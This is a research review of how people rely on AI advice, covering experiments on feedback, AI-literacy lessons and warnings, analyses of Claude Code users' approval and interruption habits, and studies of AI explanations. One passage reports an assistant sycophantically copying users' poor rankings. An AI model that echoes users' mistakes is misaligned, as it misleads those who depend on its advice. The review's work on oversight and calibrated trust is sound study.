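Feedback may not explain all the differences between these studies' results, however, because the studies also used different tasks, people and measures. None of them randomly assigned participants to see or not see the right answers. A better test would give everyone the same 30 pieces of advice. One group would see every right answer, another could spend time looking answers up, and a third would see none. Everyone would then judge a fresh set of right and wrong recommendations without feedback. If practice alone improves judgement, all three groups should do better than newcomers.

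### Does using AI change the ability to check it?

Practice might also change how well people find errors. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, tested this with 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. A randomly chosen two-thirds got an AI drafting assistant for three months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). Attorneys who didn't know who had used AI then graded the work.

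Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that the assistant improved the lawyers' drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. On day 90, the lawyers also reviewed a patent application without AI. This task is more relevant here because someone checking an AI's work also has to find faults in a draft.

Lawyers with at least seven years' experience reviewed better if they had been using the assistant. A Korean-language forum summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), puts the gain at 0.45 standard deviations. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, and Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that more of their scores were high and more were low. Autor told Lichtenberg that AI made performance more equal but skill less equal.

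The data don't support so strong a conclusion. According to the forum summary, only 24 juniors did the unaided review, and seven of them had worked without the assistant. With groups that small, the margin of error on the juniors' result is roughly plus or minus 0.9 standard deviations, so they could have gained or lost as much as the senior lawyers gained. A split into high and low scores among 17 people is also weak evidence.

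Part of the seniors' gain may come from training rather than from using AI. The study's preregistered plan, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), shows that the lawyers with the assistant were also trained to use AI for patent work. Nordqvist notes that only 91 of the 133 participants completed the whole study. Google ran and paid for the study, and all six of Autor's co-authors work there.

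Still, the result is evidence that using AI does not always erode the skill needed to check it, despite the fall in doctors' unaided detection of adenomas. So is an experiment by Lira (2025), in which people who practised writing with AI improved more on a writing test a day later than those who practised without it.

A trial with law students gave mixed results. The University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* suggests that early help from AI may give students a better analysis to build on later. But when everyone used AI to revise a legal memo, weak drafts often improved while strong ones sometimes got worse. The students with strong drafts may have accepted changes they should have rejected. Some of the pattern would appear anyway, because drafts that score unusually well partly by luck tend to score lower the next time, whoever revises them.

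## Experiments that teach people how AI works

Chatbot users often don't find out which answers were wrong, and even people who see every error learn from them slowly. Teaching people how AI works and where it fails might be quicker. But someone who has just read about a chatbot's invented facts might start rejecting its good answers too.

### Selective and general scepticism

A lesson produces selective scepticism if people reject more wrong recommendations but still accept the right ones, and general scepticism if they reject more of both. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 recommendations, and someone accepts 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. After a lesson, they reject a random fifth of the recommendations they used to accept, leaving 56 right ones and 8 wrong ones. Their over-reliance rate, the share of wrong recommendations they accept, improves from 50% to 40%, even though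 they reject 14 more right recommendations and only two more wrong ones.

Subtracting one acceptance rate from the other gives a simple measure of how well people tell right from wrong:

Selectivity = share of right recommendations accepted − share of wrong recommendations accepted

In the example, selectivity falls from 37.5 percentage points to 30. A lesson that improves judgement should raise it.

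### A four-minute text

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. They randomly assigned some students to read about how ChatGPT predicts text, what mistakes it makes and how to use it well. The others read only a general introduction. Everyone then saw ChatGPT's solutions to eight maths puzzles, with half of the solutions wrong, and decided whether to use each solution.

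| | Taught (19 students) | Control (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 37 of 76 (49%) | 38 of 68 (56%) |
| Right solutions rejected | 28 of 76 (37%) | 13 of 68 (19%) |
| Selectivity | 14 points | 25 points |

The fall in over-reliance could easily be due to chance, while the rise in under-reliance was statistically significant. On these figures, the text made students more doubtful and, if anything, worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

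With so few students, the true effects could differ greatly from the estimates. The 95% confidence interval for over-reliance runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, and the one for under-reliance runs from a rise of 2 points to 33. A general aversion to ChatGPT could still explain the results. Puppart and Aru doubt this because aversion should have reduced over-reliance too, but over-reliance did fall slightly, and the intervals are wide enough to include an equal drop of, for example, 12 points in the acceptance of right and wrong solutions.

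The researchers also excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text, but report no similar check on the control group. Students who skim may be the ones who accept whatever ChatGPT proposes. If all five had accepted every solution, including them would have put the taught group's under-reliance at 29% and its over-reliance at 59%, slightly above the control group's.

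Rejecting ChatGPT's solution was riskier in this experiment than in ordinary use. A student who declined it had to pick from four other answers, because Puppart and Aru had removed ChatGPT's answer from the list to discourage students from automatically declining. A student who declined a correct solution to work on the puzzle alone, and then reached the same answer, could no longer give it. In ordinary use that student would have checked the recommendation and accepted it, but here they counted as under-reliant.

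Rejecting wrong solutions didn't help much either. Students in the two groups rejected 69 wrong solutions and then found the right answer 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. These students needed to be better at the puzzles as well as more skeptical of ChatGPT.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments with better results. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Chiang and Yin (2021) reduced over-reliance with a short text explaining that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. Their text told people when to doubt the AI, which is more useful for deciding which advice to question than knowing that AI sometimes makes mistakes.

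### A workshop with practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15 solved six science problems with a chatbot. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop. It covered how language models work and fail, and pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, judging the answer and revising the prompt. The practice tasks came from other subjects, so pupils couldn't solve the science problems just by repeating what they had learned.

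Each science problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but nobody told the pupils.

| | Workshop | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted complete prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

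Workshop pupils were more selective about prompts (23 points versus 12.5), but this difference could be due to chance. There is better evidence that they judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Their opinions of whether an answer was correct depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, a statistically significant difference. This second result is also more relevant to whether people accept the right recommendations, since the suggested prompts came from the exercise sheet, not an AI.

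The workshop may also have taught pupils what to do once they had doubts. When control pupils replaced a complete prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4 points lower out of 20 than when they accepted one. Workshop pupils did slightly better with their own prompts. This comparison is uncertain because control pupils rejected complete prompts only about 25 times. But it fits the Estonian results, in which students who rejected ChatGPT's solution often had nothing better to replace it with.

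Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to groups by school timetable, not at random, and didn't measure science ability beforehand. If one of the workshop classes had a better science teacher, for example, its pupils might have asked more follow-up questions anyway. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling. Despite these problems, the gap in follow-up questions is large enough to take seriously. The gap in final scores is much less convincing because it is only about 1.7 times its standard error.

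Pupils' answers to a questionnaire about generative AI were almost uncorrelated with their final scores (a correlation of .01). The questionnaire combined attitudes, trust and familiarity, including whether pupils thought they knew ChatGPT's limits, so it was not a test of AI knowledge. The AI literacy ratings of the adults who solved logic problems with ChatGPT were also a poor guide to how well they did.

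Training can also improve the recommendations themselves. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) tested this with 60 people who ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. When people's initial rankings were poor, the assistant tended to copy their mistakes. This is a form of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to go along with what its user seems to believe. Training in how to write prompts improved the advice and reduced the copying, but didn't eliminate it. A person who knows little about a subject could therefore get worse advice and be less able to recognise it.

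### Learning which questions are risky

The clearest selective effect comes from a randomised trial by Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*. The trial included 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the past six months and had no university education. One group watched an animation lasting 3 minutes and 40 seconds about asking ChatGPT health questions, another saw the same content as seven images, and a control group saw a poster about healthy eating.

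Participants then rated whether they would ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try). Some were safer requests for general information, such as what gout is, and others were riskier requests for personal advice, such as whether an uncle with gout should take corticosteroids.

| | Animation | Images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask safer questions | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
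| Intention to ask riskier questions | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (out of 5) | 4.13 | 3.70 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The figures for the animation and control groups are precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 0.1 points for safer questions, compared with a fall of 0.7 points for riskier ones. Having too few participants therefore can't alone explain the lack of change for safer questions.

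However, trust in ChatGPT also fell. People's intentions suggest that the animation made them more careful about one type of question, although the trust ratings alone would suggest that it made them generally sceptical. A person who loses confidence in ChatGPT's diagnoses may report less trust in ChatGPT overall.

The test closely matched the lesson. The images included examples of questions to try and questions to avoid, so participants may simply have remembered which type was which. Ayre and colleagues also point out that intentions don't always turn into behaviour. A person who says they would avoid asking about chest pain might still ask at night when no doctor is available.

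People who follow the rule perfectly may still be no better at recognising a wrong answer. The rule covers which questions not to ask, and answers to safer questions can also be wrong. The rule may also go out of date, because the researchers based the lesson on what ChatGPT could do between late 2023 and mid-2024.

### Telling people to be careful

Warnings are shorter than lessons and usually give people less information. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a warning in four experiments with 131 people, who classified either geometric shapes or images that might be real or AI-generated. Participants first classified 216 images alone. In a later session, they classified images again with advice that the researchers had made up but attributed to an AI image classifier. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered.

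All participants learned beforehand that the AI performed well but could make errors. Half were also told to stay cautious, decide for themselves when to rely on it, and pay attention to their intuition.

| | Urged to be cautious | Information only |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Selectivity | 40.9 points | 39.8 points |

The groups behaved almost identically. When the AI was correct and contradicted a person's earlier answer, people in both groups switched to the correct answer about 74% of the time. In a more sensitive analysis, which compared each person's performance with and without advice, the cautious group benefited slightly less from correct advice. Wrong advice also harmed it slightly less, but that difference could be due to chance.

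In their abstract, Peters and Scharlau write that the instruction made performance worse. Their results support only the weaker conclusion that it didn't help, because the estimates of how much each group improved with advice overlap considerably. The instruction also didn't clearly lower participants' reported trust, so it was a weak test of distrust. Participants' trust did fall during the period of bad advice, so seeing errors seems to have affected them more than reading about errors.

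A stronger warning can lower trust in AI without making people resist a particular falsehood. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) studied how a misleading AI-generated article influenced people's reasoning. Its two experiments had 1,223 participants in total, according to a preprint. The Royal Society version reports that a warning about AI's unreliability reduced general trust in AI-generated information but not the article's influence. A simple disclaimer had no effect either, but correcting the article's content did reduce its influence.

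One reason may be that the article was just as influential when people thought a human had written it. If readers paid little attention to where the claims came from, lowering their opinion of the source would not have changed much, whereas a correction gave them a reason to reject the claims themselves.

In a randomised trial in medical education, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) also reported that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. But Peters and Scharlau cite an experiment in which disclaimers reduced over-reliance, and suggest that this may be because the disclaimers stayed on the screen throughout.

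Teaching people how a language model works may lower their trust in AI little more than warning them about its limitations does. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the role of a language model in training, while 133 did a control activity that also discussed AI's limitations. The role-players rated their AI literacy more than half a standard deviation higher afterwards. But trust fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among the role-players and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the control group.

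### Doctors with 20 hours of training

People can still be misled by wrong advice after much longer training. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases.

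| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points for reasoning and 18 for the top diagnosis. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the whole gap came from the other three cases, the gap in those cases would be about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

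Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong recommendations worsened the doctors' performance through automation bias. That is likely, but the trial can't show by how much, because it had no group working without AI. The comparison group received correct recommendations, which may have raised its scores. If doctors working alone would have scored 70% on the three altered cases, for instance, part of the gap between the groups would come from the help of correct recommendations, and only the rest from the harm of wrong ones.

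The trial doesn't show that the training failed, either. Every doctor had completed it, and untrained doctors might have accepted even more of the errors. Testing the training would require giving both correct and incorrect advice to trained and untrained doctors.

### Which lessons worked?

| Study | Length | Content | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | About 4 minutes | Facts and tips | Accepting solutions | More right solutions rejected; no clear change for wrong ones |
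| Clerc and colleagues | 2 hours | Facts and practice | Judging answers, asking questions | Better judgements and more questions, but no random assignment |
| Ayre and colleagues | Under 4 minutes for the animation | Facts and examples of risky questions | Intention and trust | Selective change in intention; lower general trust |
| Peters and Scharlau | Brief instruction | Warning | Accepting advice | Almost no change |
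| Spearing and colleagues | Warning before reading | Warning | Trust and reasoning | Lower trust; no less influence |
| Qazi and colleagues | 20 hours | Facts, prompting and critical evaluation | Diagnosis | Wrong advice still lowered scores; no untrained group |

Length alone doesn't explain these results. The Estonian text and the Australian animation took about the same time, but the text seems to have made students more sceptical of correct solutions, while the animation changed people's intentions for only some questions.

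The content probably matters more. Knowing that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes doesn't help a student decide whether a particular solution is wrong. The animation instead gave people a way to sort questions before asking them, and the French workshop gave pupils practice at judging answers and following up on weak ones.

But the outcomes also differ in difficulty. It is easier to say that you would avoid a type of question you have just learned to avoid than to find the mistake in a plausible solution to a maths puzzle. If Ayre and colleagues had asked participants to pick out wrong health answers, the animation might have seemed no more effective than the Estonian text.

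The evidence for practice comes mainly from the French workshop, which was also much longer than the text and the animation. A fairer experiment would randomly assign people to two hours of facts or two hours of practice, measure how many right and wrong recommendations they accept on new tasks, and test them again some weeks later. The French pupils took their test after two days, and the Estonian and Australian participants took theirs immediately.

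Experienced users may also need different lessons from newcomers. Most participants in the survey by Ryser and colleagues already knew that AI can hallucinate, and the Estonian students who read the longer text didn't report learning significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations than the control group did. Another list of failures may teach such users little. Ayre and colleagues recorded how often participants used ChatGPT but didn't test whether the lesson's effects varied with frequency of use. They did test for differences by age, gender, health literacy, digital literacy and initial trust.

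## What usage records show as users gain experience

A company that runs a chatbot or coding tool can record when each user signed up, how many sessions they have had and which of the AI's actions they approved. Such records can cover far more people than an experiment can. But they rarely include the right answers, so the company can count how often users accept the AI's proposals but usually can't tell how often they should have. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published three sets of figures relevant to users' level of experience, and all have this problem.

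### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

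Users can also interrupt Claude Code while it works. A turn is the period from when Claude Code starts working to when it stops. People who had used it for around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. But the rise in automatic approval could also mean that people gradually come to trust the agent and stop checking because nothing bad has happened yet. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that interruptions rise only slightly, and that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

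That low rate is weak evidence of inattention. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a user who dislikes the result can wait for the turn to end and then ask for changes, which doesn't count as an interruption.

The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% is also weak evidence that experienced users are more vigilant. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% Claude Code was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. These figures combine all users, so they don't show whether experienced users interrupt more because they are more alert or because they are less patient.

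The change in approvals may explain some of the rise in interruptions, because users who no longer approve each action have to interrupt to stop a bad one instead of refusing it. The shift from 20% to 40% automatic approval would explain the whole rise only if people interrupted 21% of turns in automatically approved sessions and 1% in the others. This assumes that new and experienced users behave the same within each kind of session, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. A gap that large seems unlikely, so something else probably contributed. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

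The most experienced users in these data are also unusual. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published the analysis on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions had therefore used Claude Code for no more than five months, averaging about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than most to let it run from the start. Anthropic had also released a better model by the time they reached their 750th session, and giving a better model more freedom can be good trust calibration.

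### Telling supervision from trust

The most useful extra data would show whether users interrupt the agent when they need to. Suppose two experienced users each have 1,000 turns, and the agent makes a serious mistake in 100 of each user's turns. The first user stops 60 of the bad turns and 30 harmless ones, while the second stops 10 bad turns and 80 harmless ones, mostly because the agent is slow. Both users would have an interruption rate of 9% in the records, although the first catches six times as many mistakes.

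Anthropic could also follow the same accounts over time. If people who eventually reached 750 sessions were already approving everything in 40% of their first 50 sessions, experience did not change how often they did so. If they began at 20% like everyone else, their behaviour changed, and the next step would be to compare tasks of similar difficulty on the same model.

Data on Anthropic's own staff come a little closer to measuring whether trust followed performance. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. It is reasonable to intervene less often when an agent becomes more reliable. However, Claude classified which tasks were difficult and which had succeeded, and the averages don't show whether staff dropped unnecessary interventions or useful ones.

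People may also check less of what an AI produces because they don't have time to read it all. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. In response, employees build tools that help them monitor the agents. An employee who approves actions automatically for lack of time might trust the agent no more than before.

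### Approving 97% of permission requests

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through without reading. It was arguing for asking users less often, so it had a reason to favour that interpretation.

An approval rate can't show over-reliance unless we know which requests deserved approval. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and two users each reject 30. Both have a 97% approval rate, but one could have rejected all 20 dangerous requests and the other none of them.

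| | Careful user | User who rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 970 (97%) | 970 (97%) |
| Dangerous requests rejected (of 20) | 20 | 0 or 1 |
| Safe requests rejected (of 980) | 10 | 29 or 30 |
| Over-reliance rate | 0% | About 97% |

Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, in which case even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

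Users were much less likely to approve plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented. So they don't approve everything out of habit, and they may concentrate on the decisions that matter most. But people also reject plans when they change their minds about what they want, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the plan was bad.

The 97% also leaves out people who had stopped receiving requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If the most trusting users switch them off as they gain experience, the remaining requests go to more cautious people, so the approval rate could fall even as overall reliance rises.

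Researchers can conclude much more from users' decisions when they already know the right answer. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic planted one clearly dangerous command in each session, and 86% of the testers approved it. Approval was more common late in long sessions. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so programmers may be more careful with their own code.

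### The change of default

From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans no longer asked by default for approval of each action. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would make the same change the following week.

The August change makes later comparisons between newcomers and experienced users hard to interpret. Before then, a session ran without the requests only if the user had chosen to stop them. Now newcomers who have never opened the settings also have sessions without them. Suppose newcomers run 90% of their sessions this way, while long-time users run only 70% because some have chosen to keep the requests. A chart like the one from February would then show reliance falling with experience, even if nobody's trust had changed.

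The default may have affected the February figures too. Anthropic notes that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it. Someone who wanted fewer interruptions from the start might take 30 sessions to find the setting.

Anthropic could use the change to measure how much the default matters by comparing the first 20 sessions of people who signed up shortly before 14 August with those of people who signed up shortly after. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, so a large difference in how much freedom they gave the agent would come mainly from the default. Accounts on the Enterprise plan kept the old default for longer, so Anthropic could use them to check whether something else changed at the same time.

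### Do long-time users get better results?

The main evidence on ordinary chats comes from the March 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else.

| Comparison | Long-time users' advantage in success rate |
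|---|---|
| All conversations | About 5 percentage points |
| Within the same narrowly defined task | About 3 points |
| Same task, also adjusting for model, country and type of use | About 4 points |

The report's summary describes the advantage as a 10% higher success rate, which is a relative figure and not ten percentage points.

The adjustments matter because newer and longer-term users use Claude for different things. AI research and revising manuscripts were among the tasks whose users had been on Claude longest, while newer users were more common in conversations about haikus, sports scores and party food. Comparing people within the same task removes much of that difference.

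Claude read the transcripts and judged which conversations had succeeded. Anthropic (2026) introduced this measure in the January edition, after comparing Claude's judgements with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations. Anthropic described the measure as "directionally accurate", meaning good enough to show which of two groups does better but not to give exact success rates.

Even the direction of the measured difference could be wrong if Claude mislabels one group's conversations more often than the other's. Suppose 60 of every 100 conversations succeed in each group, and Claude labels 54 of those as successes. Suppose it also mislabels 12 of the 40 failures as successes among newer users, and 16 among long-time users, whose requests are clearer and whose conversations end more neatly. The measured success rates would then be 66% and 70%, although the true rates are equal.

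Transcripts can be especially misleading for studying over-reliance. If a user accepts a wrong answer, thanks Claude and leaves, the transcript looks more successful than if the user had noticed the error and argued about it.

If the advantage is real, it may come from practice, as people learn to give Claude the background it needs or to break a large job into parts. Early adopters may instead have been more skilled from the start. Comparing people within the same task doesn't rule this out, because an accountant and a student can ask for the same financial analysis but differ greatly in how well they describe it.

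Dropout can also create a gap, as it can in surveys. If users who get poor results are more likely to stop using Claude, those who remain will have a higher average success rate even if nobody has improved. Anthropic acknowledges both problems but describes the results as consistent with learning by doing.

Anthropic's later *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to their usage. It treated time since sign-up differently, as a rough measure of enthusiasm, because it separates early adopters from later ones. That makes sense, but it also means the March comparison was partly between more and less enthusiastic people.

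Subject knowledge could also explain some of the gap. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had Claude rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Verified success requires evidence such as passed tests or the user's explicit confirmation. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

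If a 13-point gap between novices and intermediates also applied to chats, newer users would need to have about 30 more novice conversations per 100 than experienced users to account for a four-point advantage. Subject knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage unless the groups differ a lot. The knowledge ratings are also uncertain. Claude based them partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a conversation that went well might make its user look knowledgeable. A successful session also doesn't mean that the user checked the work. In the study by Ma and colleagues, even data-science experts missed an agent's built-in error.

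To isolate the effect of practice, Anthropic would need to follow the same people over time and allow for improvements in the models. Suppose a group's success rate rises by 8 percentage points in its first six months, but today's newcomers also do 5 points better than newcomers did six months ago. Practice could then explain only about 3 points of the group's rise. The calculation would also have to include only people who stayed, comparing their results with their own earlier ones, because the average could rise if less successful users left.

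Even if practice does make users more successful, that wouldn't show that their trust is better calibrated. Someone who writes clearer requests can get more right answers without becoming any better at spotting wrong ones.

### Delegating less in chats

Long-time users gave Claude Code more freedom, but in chats they were much less likely than newer users to hand over a task with little further discussion. They more often worked through it with Claude in several rounds. The chat pattern fits the decline in willingness to delegate in the six-wave US survey, and Anthropic notes that it contradicts its earlier guess that experienced users would automate more.

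The two findings are compatible, because a programmer can let an agent edit files without approval for ten minutes and then spend an hour working with it to revise the result. This programmer would look hands-off by the number of approvals but closely involved by the number of rounds of discussion.

Delegation also changes for reasons unrelated to any one person's experience. Across all chat users, the share of conversations that handed over a task in this way rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory of earlier conversations, may have contributed to the fall.

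### Students' conversations with known answers

Researchers can measure reliance much more directly when they know the right answers. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied 315 conversations in which 182 students at a US university used ChatGPT (GPT-4) for quiz problems in subjects such as chemistry and economics. The study took place in autumn 2023, when most students did not know the tool well. For 30 minutes of a study session, they worked with ChatGPT instead of the fellow students they normally worked with.

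Teaching assistants graded the final answers. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether ChatGPT's replies were correct and addressed the student's question, and whether the student followed them.

| ChatGPT's replies | Followed, final answer right | Followed, final answer wrong | Not followed, final answer right | Not followed, final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant (212) | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 |
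| Right but not relevant (47) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| Wrong (56) | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

Students followed 30 of the 56 wrong replies, an over-reliance rate of 54%. They followed 131 of the 212 right and relevant replies (62%) and didn't follow the rest, an under-reliance rate of 38%. They followed right replies only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and this difference, their selectivity, could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's published records don't allow a calculation like this.

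In Zheng and colleagues' study, students were about as likely to fail by ignoring right advice from ChatGPT as by following wrong advice. They ignored right advice and answered wrong in 46 of 212 cases (22%), and followed wrong advice and answered wrong in 13 of 56 (23%). Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not over-rely on ChatGPT, citing the 46 wrong answers after students ignored good advice and only 14 after they followed bad or irrelevant advice. But ChatGPT gave good advice far more often than bad, so students had more chances to ignore it.

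Even when students followed a correct and relevant reply, half of their answers were still wrong. One student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy, received the correct one, and then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently forgetting to convert degrees Celsius to kelvin. This would count as good use of advice in an acceptance rate but as a failure in a final score.

However, students who followed replies labeled wrong ended up with the right answer 57% of the time, slightly more often than those who followed replies labeled right. This may be because GPT-4o, which assigned the labels, was instructed to mark a whole conversation wrong if any reply contained an error, so a conversation with one error and then a correct solution would count as wrong.

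Ordinary labelling mistakes could have a similar effect. In a check of fewer than 30 conversations, GPT-4o's labels matched human labels more than 85% of the time. If it marked 10% of correct conversations as wrong and 10% of wrong ones as correct, about half of the 56 conversations marked wrong would actually have been correct. The true over-reliance rate could then be well above or below 54%.

The study also provides little evidence about experience. Almost half of the students consulted ChatGPT on only one problem, and none had more than half an hour with it. Zheng and colleagues tried to trace how students' reliance changed from one problem to the next, but the most common sequence of two outcomes occurred only five times.

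### Adding known answers to long histories

Software companies could combine these approaches by tracking what happens to code after people accept it. If a change later fails a test, or another programmer has to undo it, accepting it was probably a mistake. A company could compare how often the same user accepted changes that later failed and changes that lasted, after 10, 100 and 700 sessions. A user whose trust was becoming better calibrated would accept fewer of the changes that failed but still accept most of the others.

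This would miss errors that nobody finds, and it would be much harder to do outside programming. Claude's records don't show whether someone who asked for a laptop recommendation bought the laptop or liked it. They also don't show checking that happens elsewhere, such as a phone call to a pharmacist after a chat about medicines.

A company's records also start only when a person opens an account. Someone who joined Claude last week may have used ChatGPT every day since 2022, but Anthropic counts them as a newer user in its comparison. If many newer users have experience with other chatbots, the comparison will understate any effect of experience with generative AI in general. Anthropic already links survey answers to usage records, so it could ask people when they first used any chatbot.

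## How knowledge of AI changes the explanations people want and what explanations do

The explanation given with an AI recommendation, such as a sentence of reasons, a confidence score or several pages of working, often convinces people to accept it. Usage records can show that they accepted it, but rarely why. People who know how AI works may want different explanations from people who don't, and may make better use of them.

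An explanation can please people or raise their trust without helping them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. For example, a patient who reads a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis could feel satisfied and confident but end up worse off. Researchers often measure only satisfaction or trust, and seldom compare people who know different amounts about AI. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) noted that few papers addressed users' different levels of AI literacy. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) reported that knowledge of how user characteristics relate to AI explanations was still limited.

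### Reasons, announcements and numbers

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compares two groups with different levels of AI knowledge. One group was 96 US students on a university AI course. The other was 83 US adults from an online work platform who had never taken an AI class and rated their own knowledge of AI and programming at the lowest level. The groups were similar in age and education.

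Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and needed robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made identical moves, sometimes successfully and sometimes not, and differed only in their explanations. One robot gave a reason for each move in ordinary language, and another only announced the move. The third displayed unlabelled numbers, the program's estimates of how good each available move was. Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities.

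Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons first overall. They disagreed about the other two, as the table shows.

| Quality | Ranked higher by AI students | Ranked higher by people without AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot | No clear difference | Announcements |
| Understandability | Announcements | Announcements |
| Intelligence | Numbers | No clear difference |
| Friendliness | Announcements | Announcements |
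| Deserving a second chance after failing | No clear difference | Announcements |

Across all five qualities, the AI students' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher were about 2.15 times those of the other group. They found its numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet thought the robot was more intelligent.

Their written comments help explain this. Many AI students took the numbers as a sign of an algorithm at work, and thought they could use them to find faults if the robot failed. Some people without AI knowledge were impressed because they couldn't understand the numbers. One wrote that, after failing to understand the robot's output, "I deemed it to be intelligent". This group also liked the announcements because they confirmed that the robot was doing what it said, a reason the researchers had not expected.

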